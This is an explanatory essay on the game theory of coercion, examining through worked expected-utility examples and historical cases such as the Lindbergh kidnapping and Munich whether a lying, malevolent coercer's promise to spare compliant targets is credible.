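# Would a deceptive, malevolent agent keep its promises to those who comply with it?

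## What does a coercer promise, and why might it not deliver?

Coercion means getting someone to do something by threatening to harm them if they refuse. Muggers, blackmailers and governments all do it, and much of the theory about it comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A coercive demand typically combines a threat with an assurance. A kidnapper who tells a family "pay and she goes free" is threatening to hurt the girl if they refuse and promising not to if they pay. Scholars have written a lot about when to believe the threat but less about the assurance, which looks weakest when it comes from someone who lies freely and enjoys doing harm. Would such an agent spare the people who obey it? If it might not, is there still a reason to obey?

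The coercer is the party making the demand, and the target is the person, group or state facing it. The target can comply or defy. The coercer betrays a target that complies if it harms the target anyway or withholds what it promised.

The 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son is a well-known case of a coercer failing to deliver what he promised. In a ransom note printed by Time, the kidnapper asked for $50,000, warned the family against telling the police and wrote that the "child is in gut care". When the family's go-between, John Condon, asked the man who met him whether the boy was alive, the man replied, "The baby is not dead," according to PBS's *The Lindbergh Baby Kidnapping Trial*. At a later meeting Condon handed over the money and got directions to a boat called the Nelly, which Lindbergh searched for by air along the coast but never found. His son was already dead.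 According to the FBI, a blow to the head had apparently killed him shortly after the abduction, and PBS allows that it may have been an accident on the ladder from the nursery. By the time Condon paid, neither paying nor refusing could have changed what happened to the child. Taking money for a promise he could no longer keep is good evidence that the kidnapper was a liar, but fairly poor evidence that he was cruel.

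### The threat and the assurance

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only alongside a second statement, usually unspoken: "And if you stop I won't." If the speaker means to shoot either way, the listener has no reason to stop. Schelling would sometimes hint to one of his children that bad behaviour would make him angry, only for another child to point out that "Daddy's mad already", which made the threat worthless.

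Sometimes a coercer states both the promise and the threat. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling quotes Herodotus on the Persians' instructions to their envoys to the Ionian cities. If the cities abandoned their allies, the Persians would not burn their houses or temples or treat them more harshly than before. If the cities fought and lost, the Persians would sell the people as slaves, castrate the boys, carry the girls off to Bactria and confiscate the land.

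More often the assurance is implicit. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) argues that every coercive threat includes one. By his definition, "I'm going to kill you" with no demand attached isn't coercion, because the listener can do nothing to avoid the harm except fight. He cites a senior Bush administration official who, when asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, said "Take a number." That answer left Tehran with no idea what behaviour, if any, would keep it safe. Pauly also cites the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and who therefore says what he likes.

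How believable a coercer's assurance is depends partly on what the coercer demands. Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop the target from starting something, from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make it act. In deterrence, each day that the target holds back and isn't attacked is a little more evidence that holding back is safe. In compellence, the target has to give something up before it can find out whether the coercer will keep its word. Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem. His example was an order to move back a mile, which has to come with a promise not to shoot and another not to demand a second mile.

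In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro say that a rational target considers both how likely the coercer is to follow through if the target resists and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target gives in. Keeping the promise therefore takes more than withholding the threatened punishment. A blackmailer who takes the money, keeps the photographs and later asks for more has broken it, even though he hasn't carried out his threat. Writing elsewhere about American foreign policy, Monteiro puts the whole requirement in one condition, that adversaries must expect punishment "if and only if they defy us".

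### Four endings

Once the coercer has made its demand, the rest of the encounter is short. The target moves, complying or defying. Then the coercer moves, and can harm the target or leave it alone. Two choices followed by two choices make four endings:

- The target defies and the coercer harms it. The threat was real.
- The target defies and the coercer leaves it alone. The threat was a bluff.
- The target complies and the coercer leaves it alone. The assurance held.
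- The target complies and the coercer harms it anyway.

If the harm is equally severe whenever it occurs, the last of these is the worst for the target, which bears both the burden of obeying and the punishment for disobeying.

An early model includes all four outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, set up a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The usual simple model has only three outcomes, because the coercer has no move after the target concedes. In Pauly's diagram of it, the coercer issues a threat, the target defies or concedes, and if the target defies, the coercer punishes or withholds punishment. The diagram in the post *Extortion and trade negotiations* likewise gives the extorter a further move only if the victim resists. Pauly's second diagram lets the coercer choose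 whether to punish after a concession too.

Modellers have tended to leave out the branch in which a coercer punishes a target that complied, mostly because punishing takes resources that a coercer that already has what it wanted would be wasting. Cebul and colleagues also point to the Cold War, when either superpower could devastate the other and a promise not to attack an opponent who kept still seemed believable even unspoken. Pauly rejects the assumption that coercers stop as a general rule, chiefly because they don't fully control what happens after a target gives in. A simpler problem for this report is that some coercers gain something from the harm itself, so punishing a compliant target wouldn't be a waste for them.

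### Deceptive and malevolent

"Deceptive" and "malevolent" mean different things, though people tend to run them together. A deceptive agent is willing to say whatever serves its ends, true or false, so its words alone are no guide to what it will do. If it always lied, one could believe the opposite of everything it said. A kidnapper who plans to release his captive says "pay and she goes free", and so does one who plans to kill her, so the family learns nothing from hearing it. They can still learn from his conduct. Schelling observed in his earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player's moves can also be designed to mislead, but that they carry evidence of a kind that "mere speech" does not.

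Other things equal, a malevolent agent would rather its target suffered. An indifferent agent has no such preference and will hurt people or leave them alone depending on what it stands to gain.

An agent can be malevolent without being deceptive, or deceptive without being malevolent. Imagine a sadist who always keeps his word. If he promises to release a prisoner in return for a confession, he does, even though he would rather hurt him. If he intends to hurt the prisoner regardless, he says so, and probably gets no confession. Now imagine a thief who lies about having a gun but takes no pleasure in frightening people. Once he has the wallet he leaves, because staying to hurt someone would waste time and add risk. The sadist spares people who comply because he promised to, and the thief does so because he has no reason to hurt them. An agent with the sadist's tastes and the thief's willingness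 to lie has neither reason, so if it does spare anyone, the explanation must lie in its circumstances.

An extremely malevolent agent may have nothing to negotiate with its target. Schelling wrote that if the target's pain were our greatest delight, and our satisfaction the target's greatest woe, the two sides would just hurt each other. Coercion requires a coercer that wants something from the target more than it wants the target to suffer, or that pretends to. A sufficiently nasty agent might make a demand only for the pleasure of seeing someone comply and then suffer anyway. The interesting cases are agents with mixed motives, which would enjoy the harm but would also like the money.

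A betrayal also doesn't prove that the coercer was deceptive or malevolent. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry, about 2,300 men, agreed to surrender terms with the French general Montcalm. As the column marched out, France's Native allies attacked it and inflicted dozens of casualties, because they had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and felt that the terms had cheated them of it. Pauly, following the historian Ian Steele, reads this as a commander losing control of his coalition rather than as a trick. Japan did deceive the United States in 1941, but this required no particular malice. It kept sending diplomats to negotiate after it had already decided on war, and Pauly uses the case to show how talks can cover preparations for an attack.

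Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation for honesty differs from a reputation for restraint. Other governments may repeatedly catch a state bluffing and still find that it keeps every formal agreement it makes. A target trying to judge whether compliance will be safe would therefore learn more from how the coercer treated those who gave in than from how often it lied.

### Sparing and rewarding

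An assurance also differs from a bribe, though the two are easy to confuse. Pauly calls it "neither stick nor carrot", only the condition attached to the stick. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Weiss 2025) likewise lists assurances and inducements as separate parts of a coercive strategy. If a mugger promises not to shoot a victim who complies, he gives her nothing by keeping that promise. If he also offers her bus fare home, he is promising a reward, and he could keep either promise while breaking the other.

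The line is less obvious once the harm has begun. Returning a hostage only ends a harm that the kidnapper started, though it may look like a gift to the family. Pauly likewise complains that analysts often count the lifting of economic sanctions as a reward when it is the end of a punishment.

The lecture *Credible Commitments* defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits, and observes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails to influence the opponent. A promised reward burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the maker must then provide it. For an indifferent coercer, sparing a compliant target usually requires no sacrifice, which is a good part of why theorists saw so little problem with assurances. A malevolent coercer gives up a pleasure each time it spares someone, so sparing feels to it much like giving a reward.

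### Reasoning about the last move

Utility is a number for how good or bad an agent considers an outcome, so the sadist's enjoyment counts toward his utility just as the ransom does. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a family rates the threatened harm as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the kidnapper will carry out his threat if it refuses. Refusing then has an expected loss of 60. The expected loss from paying is the certain loss of the ransom plus the harm multiplied by the probability of betrayal. Whether paying is better therefore depends partly on that probability, which is zero in the three-ending model.

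If the coercer's words are worthless, one way to estimate such probabilities is backward induction, which means solving a game from its end. The target asks what the coercer would prefer to do at the final step, assumes that it will do that, and then works back to its own choice. Schelling found an example in the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to his captive's throat to make him say where the money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and the mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut can't tell anyone anything and the captive knows it. The captain puts the knife away. The captive stayed silent because he foresaw that the captain would not want to carry out the threat.

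Once the captive has talked, he can no longer protect himself by withholding information, and what the captain does next depends on what else the captain wants. If the captain finds killing a nuisance, he will probably leave the captive alone. If he would enjoy it, he may kill the captive, who should consider that before talking.

Game theorists also use "credible" in this sense. A listener believes a credible statement because the speaker would have reason to act on it when the time came. The speaker need not be sincere, so even a notorious liar can make a credible threat. Ellsberg noted that threats have a built-in implausibility because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off in some way. Likewise, an assurance is credible only if the coercer would have reason to keep it after the target has complied.

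Whether a coercer keeps its promise can also depend on whether its conduct will affect later dealings. In a single encounter it won't, because the parties will not meet again and nobody else will find out. In a repeated encounter, the parties do meet again, or other people are watching and will remember. *Factors of extortion scenarios* begins with a one-shot situation between two players, then adds that in practice the signal sent to others can matter too. An audience can favour restraint, since a kidnapper known for killing hostages after being paid will find fewer families willing to pay. But it can also give a coercer a reason to punish those who have complied. Pauly recounts that in 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the crew had gone free, because he was thinking about others who might consider taking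 hostages.

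## When does the risk of betrayal make it irrational to comply?

A target can distrust a coercer and still have reason to obey it. Someone who thinks a kidnapper will probably break his word may also think that refusing to pay is more dangerous. The choice depends on four numbers: the probability p that the coercer harms the target if the target defies it, the probability q that it harms the target if the target complies, the size H of the threatened harm, and the amount c that the target loses by complying, measured on the same scale as H.

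Defying has an expected cost of pH. Complying costs c for certain, and the target also suffers the harm if the coercer betrays it, so the expected cost is c + qH. Complying is therefore better only if c + qH is less than pH, or, moving the terms around, if

(p − q)H > c

The left-hand side is the harm the target can expect to avoid by complying, and the right-hand side is what the target must give up to avoid it.

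Suppose a target rates the threatened harm at 100 and the loss from complying at 20, and believes that the coercer will punish defiance with probability 0.8. Defying then has an expected loss of 80. If q is the probability that the coercer inflicts the harm despite compliance, complying has an expected loss of 20 + 100q, which is less than 80 as long as q is below 0.6. The target should therefore comply if it puts the chance of betrayal at 0.5, which makes the expected loss from complying 70, but defy if it puts the chance at 0.7, which raises that loss to 90.

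Ellsberg made a similar calculation in his lectures on blackmail, for victims who worry only about the threat. One of his cases was a New York bank teller who read a note from an elderly woman saying that she had a glass of acid and two men in the bank with her. As Casselman explains in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Ellsberg held that there is a "critical risk", a probability of punishment above which the victim should give in. Casselman puts the teller's loss at 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he refuses and she carries out the threat, and nothing if he refuses and she doesn't. The critical risk is then 20/100, or one in five. (The teller gave her $3,420. She dropped the bag on the pavement outside and ran away when somebody tried to hand it back.)

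This calculation assumes that a teller who pays is safe (q = 0). If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will throw the acid even if he pays, he should pay only if he thinks the chance would be above 50 per cent if he refused.

### Frightening threats

It can be rational to refuse a more dangerous coercer and comply with a less dangerous one. Suppose a gang harms 95 per cent of the people who refuse it and 85 per cent of those who pay. With H = 100 and c = 20 as before, paying reduces expected harm by 10 units but costs 20, so the target should refuse. If a mugger instead hurts 30 per cent of the people who refuse and nobody who pays, paying reduces expected harm by 30 units at the same cost, so the target should pay.

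Governments have reasoned this way. After the first Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee that "you will not attack us again either if we implement or not implement". Cebul and colleagues, who quote him, also cite the political scientist Scott Wolford on Germany's decision in early 1917 to resume submarine attacks on American ships. In Wolford's account, German leaders believed by then that the United States would enter the war more or less whatever they did, because Americans had lent so much money to Germany's enemies. If they were right, Germany would have gained very little by giving up the attacks. But p and q are only the target's own estimates, and a government can get them wrong.

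A coercer's strength may be a reason not to comply with it. Cebul and colleagues argue that a powerful state's threats are easier to believe because it would probably win a fight, but its assurances are harder to believe because the same strength would let it come back and demand more. Extra power therefore raises both p and q, and the theory does not predict which rises faster. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands. Describing China as more powerful made respondents more inclined to believe its threats and less inclined to believe its assurances, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both. A subset of respondents resembling policymakers gave similar answers. However, the respondents had nothing at stake, so the experiment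 is better evidence about how people think than about what a government under threat would do.

The size of the harm matters too, but only in combination with the difference between p and q, because the condition for complying can be rearranged as p − q > c/H. The table keeps c at 20 and p at 0.8.

| Size of the harm (H) | Reduction in risk needed (c/H) | Compliance is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
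| 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.798 |

If the harm is a hundred times worse, a reduction in risk a hundred times smaller is enough to justify paying. But there has to be some reduction. If p = q, then (p − q)H is zero however large H is, and the target pays 20 for nothing. So if a target says "I don't believe you'd spare me" and the coercer responds with a more horrible threat, it hasn't dealt with the objection, because the target now faces the more horrible harm whichever way it chooses. (With an astronomically large H, a difference of one in a billion would seem to be enough, which is a puzzle in its own right.)

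### Punishing people who obeyed

Economists who study crime have derived the same condition. A law is also a demand backed by a threat, and courts sometimes punish people who obeyed it. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, start from Png's 1986 model. A potential thief weighs the value of the loot, g, against a fine, f. The court fines an innocent person with probability e₁ and lets a thief off with probability e₂. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, honesty is the better choice if (1 − e₁ − e₂)f > g. A thief's chance of punishment, 1 − e₂, corresponds to p, an honest person's chance, e₁, to q, the fine to H, and the loot that an honest person goes without to c. Raising the probability of fining an innocent person therefore weakens deterrence as much as raising the probability of letting a thief off by the same amount.

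They then tested this with 48 students in Milan, who each had €10 and could take another €10 from someone else. Thieves who were fined paid €10 but kept what they had stolen. When the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else, so that stealing gained nothing, 29.2 per cent of the students stole. When they fined only half the thieves, 81.3 per cent did. When they fined every thief and also half of the students who had taken nothing, 86.5 per cent stole. The certain fine deterred few students in that version because they could easily be fined even if they didn't steal.

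In a second study, with 144 students who each decided once, the difference was larger: 75 per cent stole when half the thieves escaped the fine, and 91.7 per cent stole when half the honest students had to pay it. Rizzolli and Stanca explain the difference by how much money the students had, rather than by resentment at unfair punishment. An honest student who was fined ended up with nothing, while a thief who escaped the fine ended up with €20, and most people mind losing their last €10 more than they value a second €10. When the experimenters changed the starting sums so that both kinds of error fell on students with the same amount of money, the difference more or less disappeared.

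A €10 fine is much less serious than a kidnapping, and the students knew the exact probabilities, which real targets don't. But the point about losing one's last €10 still applies, because a coercer that betrays a compliant target harms someone who has already given something up and may be less able to bear the harm.

Complying can also make betrayal more harmful by leaving the target easier to hurt. A town that opens its gates to a besieging army, for example, no longer has the protection of its walls if the army breaks its promise. Suppose that betrayal would cost the target in the running example 150, while punishment for defiance would still cost 100. Complying now has an expected cost of 20 + 150q, which is below 80 only if q is below 0.4. A target that put the chance of betrayal at 0.5 would therefore be wrong to comply, although complying was rational under the original figures.

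### Demands that keep coming

Blackmailers tend to come back with new demands. Suppose the coercer never harms the target while it pays, but each payment brings another demand for 20 with probability 0.75. The target expects to pay 20 now, then 0.75 × 20 = 15, then 11.25, and so on. The sum is 20/(1 − 0.75) = 80, which equals the expected cost of defying. Paying is therefore no better than refusing, even though the coercer never punishes a target that pays.

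Small changes in these assumptions can make refusing the better choice. If each payment brings another demand with probability 0.8, the target's expected total loss from paying is 100, and it should refuse at the start. If the probability stays at 0.75 but the coercer harms the target after 5 per cent of payments and then leaves it alone, the expected loss is again 100. If there is no such harm but each demand is a fifth larger than the last, a target that kept paying would expect to lose 200.

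A target that has already paid three times can't get that money back. If nothing else has changed, it faces the same choice as it did at the start, so if it was right to pay the first demand, it is right to pay the fourth. As long as its circumstances stay the same, it also gains nothing by paying for a while and refusing later, because either paying every time or refusing at once does at least as well. In practice, circumstances do change, because the target runs out of money or finds a way to get help, and paying at first to gain time may then make sense.

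Cebul and colleagues think that fear of further demands explains why weak states sometimes defy strong ones. The political scientist Todd Sechser had argued that weak states resist to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues suggest more simply that the weak state expects intolerable demands to follow whatever it does, so it sees no point in giving up the thing in dispute. Giving in may also attract other coercers, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* counts as one of the disadvantages of complying.

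In *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* (2017), Levmore and Porat argue that a victim who expects a blackmailer to return won't pay the first time, which gives blackmailers less reason to try. They therefore suggest that the law should punish a criminal only lightly for repeating a threat after the victim has submitted, so that victims stop believing the implied promise to leave them alone. They caution that this would help only if victims knew about the penalties and acted on them, and that anyone who paid regardless would be more exposed to repeated threats than before.

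The running example also assumed that the coercer leaves the target unharmed for as long as it pays. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can't commit to punishing a victim who refuses or to sparing one who pays, and who can carry out the threat only once. If the threatener would benefit from carrying it out and the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game instead has no fixed end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off because it expects the next one. The victim's safety in that model therefore depends on the repeated demands that make paying expensive.

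### Is a slim chance better than none?

A person facing something dreadful may have little patience for these calculations. If refusing means certain death and obeying means probable death, they may see no reason not to take the slim chance of surviving.

It is sometimes rational to comply for a slim chance of being spared. Suppose punishment for defiance is certain (p = 1), the harm is a loss of 100, and complying itself means a loss of 20. If the coercer betrays 70 per cent of those who comply, the expected loss is 90 from complying and 100 from defying, so the target should comply even though it will probably suffer the harm anyway. If the coercer betrays 90 per cent, the expected loss from complying rises to 110. The target should then defy, because complying would mean giving up 20 for a chance of being spared that is worth only 10.

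The argument also tends to assume that a target who defies the coercer has no chance of escaping harm. But the coercer may be bluffing, or may fail to carry out its threat. In the running example p is 0.8, so a target that refuses has a 0.2 chance of escaping harm and gives up nothing. If complying would raise that chance to 0.3, the target would be giving up 20 for an extra 0.1 chance of escape, which is again worth only 10.

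The appeal to a slim chance is most convincing when complying means losing very little compared with the threatened harm. Parents might rate the death of their child at 100 and the loss of a ransom at 1, in which case they should pay if doing so lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. So it would be unfair to call the Lindberghs irrational. They didn't know that their son was already dead, and even a small chance that he was alive and that the kidnapper would return him would have justified the ransom. A family with good evidence that the child was dead would not have had this reason to pay, because p and q would have been equal.

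### What a known liar's promise is worth

The target needs some basis for its estimate of q. The coercer will say that q is zero, but how much weight should the target give that claim if it knows the coercer is a liar?

Suppose the target thinks betrayal and restraint are equally likely before hearing any promise. The coercer wants the target to comply, so it will promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep its word. Hearing the promise therefore leaves q at 0.5.

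The promise would be informative if what coercers said depended on what they intended. Suppose those planning restraint always promised it, while those planning betrayal promised it only half the time and otherwise said nothing. Out of 100 coercers, split evenly between the two, 50 would promise restraint sincerely and 25 falsely. A target that heard the promise could then lower q from a half to a third. A promise of safety from a coercer that always lied would be even more informative, since it would prove that betrayal was coming.

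People sometimes treat an ordinary liar as though he always lied. "He's a liar and he says he'll let us go, so he's going to kill us" is a bad inference if he would have said the same thing whether or not he meant it. In the running example, a target that correctly puts q at 0.5 complies, with an expected loss of 70. If it wrongly believes that betrayal is certain, it defies, with an expected loss of 80. The opposite mistake leads to a larger expected loss when the coercer is treacherous. If the true chance of betrayal is 0.7, a target that takes the promise at face value complies and expects to lose only 20, but its expected loss is 90.

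Economists call this sort of communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending a message and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

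Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The client wants to choose an action as close as possible to the number, while the adviser wants the action to be 0.1 higher than the number. The adviser can't credibly report the exact number, because if the client believed him, he would have a reason to exaggerate. But he can credibly say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The client responds to "low" with 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.65. When the number is 0.3, the adviser wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from the two responses. Below 0.3 he prefers the response to "low", and above it he prefers the response to "high", so he has no reason to lie about which it is. If he wanted the action to be 0.25 too high, no such dividing line would exist, and the client would learn nothing from what he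 said.

More generally, Crawford and Sobel find that, if the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium available, the receiver does better as their preferences become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

The sender in the model only talks, whereas a coercer also acts afterwards, but the comparison works if we treat the coercer's intention as the fact that only the coercer knows. Coercion is then close to the extreme case, because the coercer wants the target to comply whatever it intends to do next. A coercer planning betrayal will therefore copy any message that one planning restraint would send, provided it loses nothing by sending it. In September 1938 Hitler declared that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and six months later German troops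 were in Prague. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) discusses this crisis in its treatment of false assurances. Hitler had good reason to make the declaration whether or not he meant it, so it was poor evidence of what he would do next.

A liar can still be worth listening to when both sides want the same thing. A kidnapper who wants his money has no reason to lie about where to leave it. He may also offer evidence that the family can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what they say. A photograph of the hostage holding today's newspaper is roughly that kind of message. It shows that she was alive this morning, but he can't offer the same kind of proof that he will release her, because that hasn't happened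 yet.

### Doubting the threat as well

A target can doubt a coercer's assurances and still believe its threats. Cebul and colleagues point out that doubts about one extend to the other only if the target learns something that bears on both, such as that the coercer has no sense of honour.

Suppose the target at first puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, and so expects to lose 40 by complying and 80 by defying. The target then learns that the coercer is a habitual liar.

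If this affects only the assurance, q might rise to 0.5 while p stays at 0.8. The expected loss from complying is then 70, still less than the 80 from defying, so the target should comply. But if the news also casts doubt on the threat, q might rise to 0.5 while p falls to 0.6. The expected loss from complying is still 70, but the expected loss from defying is only 60, so the target should refuse. A target may therefore have more reason to defy a coercer known to lie about everything than one known to lie only about sparing people.

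But the target shouldn't assume that p falls. Ellsberg listed several ways to make a threat believable, including putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. An irrational coercer's threats may be believable even if nobody trusts what it says. But someone wild enough to throw acid for no gain might also throw it after getting the money. Max Abrahms observed that terrorists' violence similarly makes their threats more convincing and their promises less so. Cebul and colleagues object that he links the two too closely, since a record of restraint, for example, can make a promise more believable without weakening the threat.

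A malevolent coercer doesn't need a reputation for honesty to make its threats believable either, because the target knows it would enjoy carrying them out. Its lying therefore does little to lower p. But it would enjoy harming a target who complied too, so the malevolence that keeps p high is also a reason for the target to raise q.

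## What does a malevolent agent gain by betraying someone once?

How much a target should raise its estimate of q depends on what the coercer would gain from betrayal. That gain is easiest to work out for a single encounter, where the coercer has no reputation or later dealings to protect.

The coercer decides whether to harm the target after the target has complied or defied, so its decision can't change what the target did. The decision depends on three quantities. Let m be the value the coercer places on the harm, which is positive for a sadist, zero for someone indifferent and negative for someone squeamish. Let x be the downside of inflicting the harm, including the effort, the danger and any extra punishment it might bring. Let k be the downside of leaving the target unharmed. For example, a kidnapper who frees his hostage also frees a witness who can testify against him.

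Harming the target is worth m − x to the coercer, and leaving it alone is worth −k. The coercer therefore harms the target if

m + k > x

and its gain from doing so is m + k − x.

The ransom doesn't appear in this condition. A kidnapper who has the money keeps it whether or not he hurts the hostage, and one who didn't get it goes without either way. So if compliance changes neither the coercer's tastes nor its powers, the comparison comes out the same after compliance as after defiance. A coercer that would harm a target for defying it would also harm a target that complied, and one that would spare a compliant target would also spare a defiant one. (The exception is an exact tie, where the coercer doesn't care what it does.)

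In a single encounter, if compliance changes nothing that matters to the coercer, then p = q and the target has no reason to comply.

The result holds even if the target doesn't know what kind of coercer it faces. Suppose that for 60 out of every 100 coercers who might have sent the demand, m + k is greater than x. Those 60 harm the target whatever it does and the other 40 never harm it, so p and q are both 0.6. With H = 100 and c = 20, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss is 60 from refusing and 80 from complying. If the target then finds out that the coercer is a sadist, both probabilities go up, but the target should still refuse.

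Shavell and Spier reach a similar result for threats that are costly to carry out. In their model of threats without commitment, such a threat can't extract any money, because the victim knows that an unpaid threatener would rather not bear the cost.

### What would break the result

People hand their wallets to muggers, and few of us would call them irrational. They usually have some reason to think that the mugger will treat them differently if they refuse. Several things could make that true:

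- The coercer may feel spite towards people who defy it, so that m is higher after defiance than after compliance.
- Harming the target may be a way to take what it refused to hand over. A mugger can knock his victim down and pull the wallet out of her pocket, but once she has given it to him he has no such reason to hit her.
- Compliance may change what the coercer is able to do, or how much it has to fear from leaving the target alone.
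- The coercer may expect later dealings, with this target or with others who learn what happened.
- The coercer may have bound itself in advance, so that breaking its word is impossible or expensive.

Compliance can shift the balance of power, which can make complying either safer or more dangerous. If a gang orders a man to leave town and he goes, he may be out of its reach, which raises x. But many demands have the opposite effect. Pauly points out that when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. Suppose that for an aggressor m is 3 and k is zero, and an attack would cost it 5 while the fortifications stand but 1 once they are gone. It would leave a defiant neighbour alone and attack a compliant one. Then q is greater than p, and the target would have reason to refuse even if complying cost nothing.

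Compliance can also raise k. A robber whose victim hands over her savings may face a longer sentence than one whose victim sends him away, so he has more reason to silence his victim.

Later dealings matter because harming one target can affect how others behave. The forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes a hypothetical extortionist with twenty targets, who can publish photographs of one who resists to keep the other nineteen compliant. If he had only one target and nobody was watching, he would gain nothing by publishing them.

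In *National Security Strategy*, a lecture on credible commitments, Slantchev (2014) describes three ways to make threats and promises believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Each gives the target a reason to comply only if it makes the coercer treat compliance and defiance differently. For example, a bomb that will probably go off whatever the target does is frightening, but it raises p and q together.

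### Four types of coercer

An indifferent coercer places no value on the harm it threatens. A predatory one gains something useful from the harm, such as the target's land or a weaker rival, and would still gain it by harming a target who complied. A coercer that is spiteful towards defiers wants to hurt people who refuse it but has no particular wish to hurt anyone else. A sadistic coercer enjoys hurting people whether they obey or not.

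The table shows which of each coercer's statements the target should believe in a single encounter. It assumes that the coercer loses very little by leaving the target unharmed, and that the predatory, spiteful and sadistic coercers value the harm more than what they give up to inflict it.

| Type of coercer | Is the threat credible? | Is the promise to spare credible? | Is the promise of reward credible? |
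|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | No, because harming takes effort and gains nothing | Yes, for the same reason | No, if the reward costs anything |
| Predatory | Yes | No, because the harm is still profitable | No |
| Spiteful towards defiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sadistic towards all | Yes | No, because it would enjoy the harm anyway | No |

An indifferent kidnapper who promises to free his hostage and return half the ransom would probably free her but keep the money. Killing her would take effort and gain him nothing, while returning the money would cost him half the ransom. A family deciding whether to pay should therefore not count on the refund. The hostage is in more danger if she has seen his face, because she could identify him once freed. If that risk is large enough, he will kill her without any malice, whether or not the family pays.

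If the sadist tries to reassure his target by seeming less cruel, he also weakens his threat.

Only the spiteful coercer gives the target a reason to comply. Even a coercer that dislikes defiers more than other people will spare a compliant target only if m + k falls below x once the target complies. Suppose that x is 5, k is zero, and m is 20 if the target defies the coercer and 10 if the target complies. The coercer would enjoy hurting a defiant target twice as much, but it would still hurt a compliant one, because 10 is more than 5.

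A target that doesn't know which type it faces can ignore every coercer that would treat it the same way whatever it did. What remains is simple:

p − q = (share of coercers that harm only defiers) − (share that harm only compliers)

Suppose that 30 per cent of coercers are indifferent, 45 per cent are sadistic and 25 per cent are spiteful towards defiers. Then p is 0.7 and q is 0.45. With H = 100 and c = 20, the expected loss is 70 from defying and 65 from complying, so the target should comply. If instead 40 per cent are indifferent and 15 per cent are spiteful, p falls to 0.6 and q stays at 0.45. The expected loss from defying is now 60, so the target should refuse. The sadists don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to p and q.

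Some coercers harm only people who comply, which is a reason against complying. They include an aggressor who attacks once the target has given up its fortifications, a robber who fears a witness only after a successful robbery, and the rare person who makes a demand for the pleasure of seeing someone obey and suffer anyway.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The economist Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, studied a kidnapper who would have no reason to kill his hostage even if the family refused to pay. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out the moves as follows:

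1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, the game ends.
2. He demands a ransom.
3. The family makes an offer, which can be anything from nothing to the full demand.
4. If the offer is below the demand, he may kill the hostage without considering his own interests. The lower the offer, the more likely this is.
5. If he hasn't done so, he does consider his interests, and either releases the hostage in return for the offer or kills her.
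6. The police catch him or fail to. In Selten's version the chance is the same whether the hostage is alive or dead.

A kidnapper who releases the hostage and escapes keeps the ransom. If the police catch him, the family gets its money back and he is punished. Killing the hostage is a loss to him even if he escapes, and being caught as a killer is at least as bad for him as being caught as a kidnapper.

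Backward induction starts with his deliberate choice at step 5. If he escapes, he gets what the family offered if he released the hostage, and suffers a loss if he killed her. If he doesn't escape, he is punished either way, at least as heavily for killing her as for releasing her. Releasing her is therefore better for him whatever the family has offered, even if it offered nothing.

Without step 4, the family would know that the kidnapper would release the hostage anyway, so it would offer nothing. He would expect this and not kidnap anyone, since he would be risking prison for no money. This is the p = q result again, with both probabilities at zero.

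There is still a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind, in which the family pays because the kidnapper has threatened to kill the hostage otherwise. But he would not want to carry out that threat if the family refused. Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such empty threats by requiring that each player's plan also be the best one available at every later point in the game.

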